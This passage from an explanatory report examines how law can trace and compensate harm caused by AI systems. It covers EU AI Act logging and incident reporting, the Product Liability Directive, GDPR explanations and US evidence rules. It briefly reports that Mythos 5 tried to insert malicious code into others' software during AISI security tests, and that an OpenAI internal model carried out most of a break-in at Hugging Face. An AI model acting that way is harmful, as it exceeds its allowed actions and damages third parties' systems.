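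Having more than one organisation investigate can also help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) examined an incident in its own security tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into other people's software, and Anthropic analysed the incident separately. AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was neutral. But each had a reason to look for faults on the other's side, so any conclusion they both reached would deserve more confidence than either's account alone.

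## Legal duties to explain, and rules for when the cause cannot be proved

The outside investigators at OpenAI saw only what the company agreed to show them. Lawmakers can change this by requiring companies to record, report and explain what their systems do. They can also decide who loses a lawsuit when nobody can prove what caused the harm.

### Logs and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems with sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. That would be long enough for a pharmacy customer who sees a lawyer six weeks after leaving hospital, but the pharmacy's AI assistant might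 not count as high-risk.

No company has to follow Article 12 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model released in 2026 without ever having to meet the logging rule.

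The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The low threshold makes sense because proving a cause can take months, but the developer itself judges whether the evidence meets it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the first report may be incomplete, but that the developer must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule could prevent losses like the one on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff erased the agents' old messages as they replaced the shared service.

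It is unclear whether Article 73 has any effect yet. The European Commission drafted guidance and a reporting template for a start in August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 73 among the postponed rules, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, so the duty seems to be formally in force, but it is not yet certain whom it binds.

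Separate rules already cover the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents under these rules, which are shorter for some kinds of harm. Two US states have also passed reporting laws.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most |
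| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of these models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

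Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives California's deadlines. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the public can also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, so it would not cover a wrong dose from a pharmacy's AI assistant.

These reports are of limited use to a victim. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2027. These will not show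 what caused a particular harm, though they may reveal that the same failure keeps happening, which helps to show that a harm was foreseeable.

The EU's AI Office has more useful powers for tracing the cause of harm. Under the AI Omnibus, it can order companies it supervises directly to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks a penalty for each day of delay. METR and Redwood Research could not have forced OpenAI to do any of this. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The Commission has since asked several developers about their safety practices.

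### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the deployer, such as a bank, and covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person made the final choice. Otherwise, companies could avoid the duty by having an employee approve every output. Article 86 has the same problem with dates as Article 73.

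The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes on its own. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what that phrase means in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's credit.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed her to have very good credit. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores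 from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

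The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that contradicts the real decision. They are less effective against an explanation that is true but incomplete, such as one that tells the rejected loan applicant about her income but not her postcode. She can't detect the omission herself, but a judge with the power to make the bank run the model with other inputs could.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

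For people injured by AI systems, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is more important than legal duties to explain, because an explanation does not compensate them. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm that a defective product causes, whether or not they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. This includes free software that a company supplies as part of its business, but not open-source software from outside any commercial activity.

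The Directive applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Many summaries say "after 9 December" because the original text did, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. Member states must write the Directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so and about a third of member states had published drafts.

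A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and how it works with other products. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A replay in which an updated model gives the right dose would therefore be useful evidence of a defect, but not enough to prove one.

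The Directive also partly addresses the problem of many hands. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a pharmacy that offers an assistant under its own brand may be liable alongside the model's developer. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the other. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party's mistake, such as a pharmacist's failure to check the assistant's answer, but it may owe less if the victim was at fault.

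### A claim over the wrong dose

Suppose the pharmacy is in an EU country and launches its assistant in January 2027. The customer who took twice the safe dose sues the pharmacy. He has to prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the Directive helps him wherever one of these is hard to prove.

If he first presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the conversation, the half-empty pack and his hospital records, the court has to order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include the logs, the system prompt, the leaflet and earlier complaints. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the pharmacy to present the material in an understandable form. The pharmacy can also ask for evidence, and if it shows that it needs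 his browsing history to defend itself, he may have to hand over the relevant part.

Next he has to show a defect. The court presumes one if any of these is true:

- The pharmacy fails to disclose the evidence.
- The assistant breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Recommending an overdose looks like an obvious malfunction, although the pharmacy might argue that it wasn't obvious because the figure didn't seem odd to the customer. The customer can probably prove the defect without a presumption, because people are entitled to expect that a pharmacy's assistant won't tell them to take twice the safe dose. He does not have to find out whether the figure came from the leaflet, the system prompt or the model.

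Once the claimant has proved the defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Liver damage after a painkiller overdose meets this condition. The pharmacy can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that he took far fewer tablets than the assistant told him to, or that he had already decided on the same dose after reading it on a forum.

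The case becomes harder if the pharmacy goes bankrupt and he has to sue the model's developer. The developer is liable as the maker of a component, but only if the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. Now it does matter where the figure came from. If he can't prove this even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, on two conditions:

1. Proving them would be excessively difficult for him, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
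2. He shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

Replaying the conversation with and without the outdated leaflet could help with the second condition. If the wrong dose appears nearly as often without the leaflet, the model may well have made the mistake anyway. The developer could respond with activation patching on this customer's conversation, which might show that the leaflet caused the mistake. The developer is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the pharmacy's own design, such as a system prompt that allowed dosing advice against the developer's instructions.

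Jones Day points out that the Directive does not define "plausibility", "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty", though much depends on these terms. Sweden's draft law requires the claimant to seek disclosure before relying on excessive difficulty, but Finland's does not. The word "likely" may also matter more in some countries than in others. In Ireland, a claimant already wins by showing that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the rule might add little. In Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, the rule could change the outcome of cases.

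Manufacturers can also argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland's draft rejects this defence, while Sweden and Germany plan to keep it. The defence seems weak when an assistant gives a wrong dose, because anyone could find the error by asking the assistant enough questions. It will weaken further as methods for examining models improve.

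Another defence is that the defect arose after the product went on sale. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under its control. So an AI company that changes a model every few weeks can't avoid liability by showing that the version it first sold was safe. The law blog Product Law Perspective applies the exception for software and updates to the defence about scientific knowledge, but the Directive's text does not.

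### Harms that the Directive leaves out

The Directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, except property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy without one of these harms. The rejected loan applicant and older job seekers whom a hiring tool disadvantages can't use it, so they have to rely on data protection, discrimination or ordinary negligence law, where these presumptions don't apply.

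Hugging Face couldn't have used the Directive either, even if its break-in had happened in Europe, because it is a company. In any case, OpenAI was still testing the internal model behind most of the attack and had not put it on the market.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims in which the victim must prove fault, and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It also contained a presumption of causality. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the system's output, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output unless the defendant rebutted it. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The proposal would have helped the loan applicant connect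 a careless developer to her low score, but not prove that she lost the house because of the refusal.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament returned to the dispute on 22 October 2026, during a debate on international rules for AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, which he said had shown "a big reluctance" to agree. He also said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Shortly before, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

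The parties that support the Commission's president disagree about the directive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialists want it back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

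Benifei has the stronger argument about compensation. The AI Act can help a victim prove that a company broke a rule, but it gives no general right to damages, and its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It is less clear that the old proposal would have solved the problem, since it didn't address the link between an AI system's output and the harm. It also still required fault, so it didn't resolve van Sparrentak's charger example.

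### How US courts fill gaps in the evidence

US law has no single equivalent of the Product Liability Directive, and courts there are still working out when software counts as a product. But victims have a strong means of getting evidence in discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange it. Each side can demand relevant material that is proportionate to the case and not legally privileged, and can question the other side's staff under oath. Claimants in much of Europe can get far less. Discovery still relies on the company to find and hand over what it has, as the missing Tesla data showed.

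To prove that a design was defective, plaintiffs in many states have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For an AI system, that could mean testing the model with a different filter or system prompt. Plaintiffs in California have had an easier option since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. They can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could help the families suing OpenAI prove a defect, but they would first have to prove causation, the most disputed part of their cases.

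Sometimes an accident is evidence of fault. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court inferred negligence because barrels don't normally fall out of windows if people take care. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". US courts can similarly infer that a product was defective when it fails in a way that normally happens only if something is wrong with it. This reasoning would apply well to a self-driving car that suddenly steers into a wall, but not to a refused loan, since banks refuse loans every day for good reasons.

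The inference usually requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, which is a problem when several companies built the system. California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him use the inference against all of them, which gave them a reason to explain what happened. A court could treat a pharmacy, a model developer and a leaflet supplier the same way. However, these companies may not know what happened inside one another's systems, while the doctors and nurses had at least been in the same hospital.

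US courts can also punish a party for losing evidence. Under the federal rules, a party that should have expected a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. If it doesn't, and records are lost that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss. But the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, usually hasn't broken this rule.

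Two Senate bills would move the law in different directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs in federal court. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish model cards and specifications. The RISE Act rewards transparency, but victims would lose some of their claims in return for documents that contain little information about any single decision.

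### Whether victims should have to open the model

These rules reflect a disagreement about whether a court needs to understand how a system produced a harmful output. The legal scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024) that it does. In his view, the EU's liability proposals mainly helped courts check whether a company had followed the rules, but a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system worked and why it made the harmful decision. Without one, the victim can't argue the case properly, the defendant can't answer it, and the court decides without knowing the real cause.

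Supporters of strict liability reply that victims should not have to examine the model at all, just as the owner of an exploding charger does not have to explain its circuits. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

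The supporters of strict liability are right about the pharmacy's customer. The answer was dangerous whatever produced it, and an analysis of the model's features would add months and large legal fees to a case that he can prove with a screenshot and a blood test. It would also be unfair to make his compensation depend on whether researchers can interpret a particular network.

But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. The claimant must still prove that the product caused the harm, and usually that it was defective. In the lawsuits over suicides, neither strict liability nor the complete explanation Grozdanovski wants would establish what the person would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

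Grozdanovski's argument is strongest where the reason for an output decides the case. A rejected applicant may need to know whether a bank's model relied on her postcode as a stand-in for race. A pharmacy that bought its model from another company may need to show that the wrong dose came from the model and not from the pharmacy's system prompt. If the law presumes the pharmacy liable and only the developer can test the model, the pharmacy has a right to rebut the presumption but little means of doing so. It can pursue the developer afterwards, but it will still lack the evidence. Even these cases need only a but-for test on the postcode or the system prompt, not a full account of the model. Post-hoc explanations that merely look convincing would not make the trial fairer.

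Presumptions are a compromise between the two positions, and they can produce wrong results in both directions. Suppose a defect adds 500 injuries to the 1,000 that would have happened anyway. Without a presumption, all 1,500 victims may lose, because none can show that the defect probably caused their injury. If the court presumes causation because the injuries are typical of the defect, all 1,500 may win, and the company pays for three times the harm it caused. If the court instead awarded each victim a third of their losses, the company would pay about the right total, but the 500 people it injured would get too little.

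The design of a presumption also affects what companies choose to learn about their own systems. If victims have to prove everything, a company benefits from a system that nobody can examine. The rule on excessive difficulty reverses this incentive. A developer that can't explain its model may be unable to rebut the presumption, so it has a reason to keep good logs and pay for research into how its models work.

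The rule on disclosure is less well designed. It punishes a company that withholds evidence, but covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it doesn't reach a company that never kept a log. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but many logs are deleted within weeks. The Directive allows courts to presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but so far the law requires logging in only a few regulated fields. Courts could close this gap by presuming a defect whenever a company can't produce records that a careful company would have kept. For conversations about health, they would also have to accept that a company may delete records early to protect the people in them.
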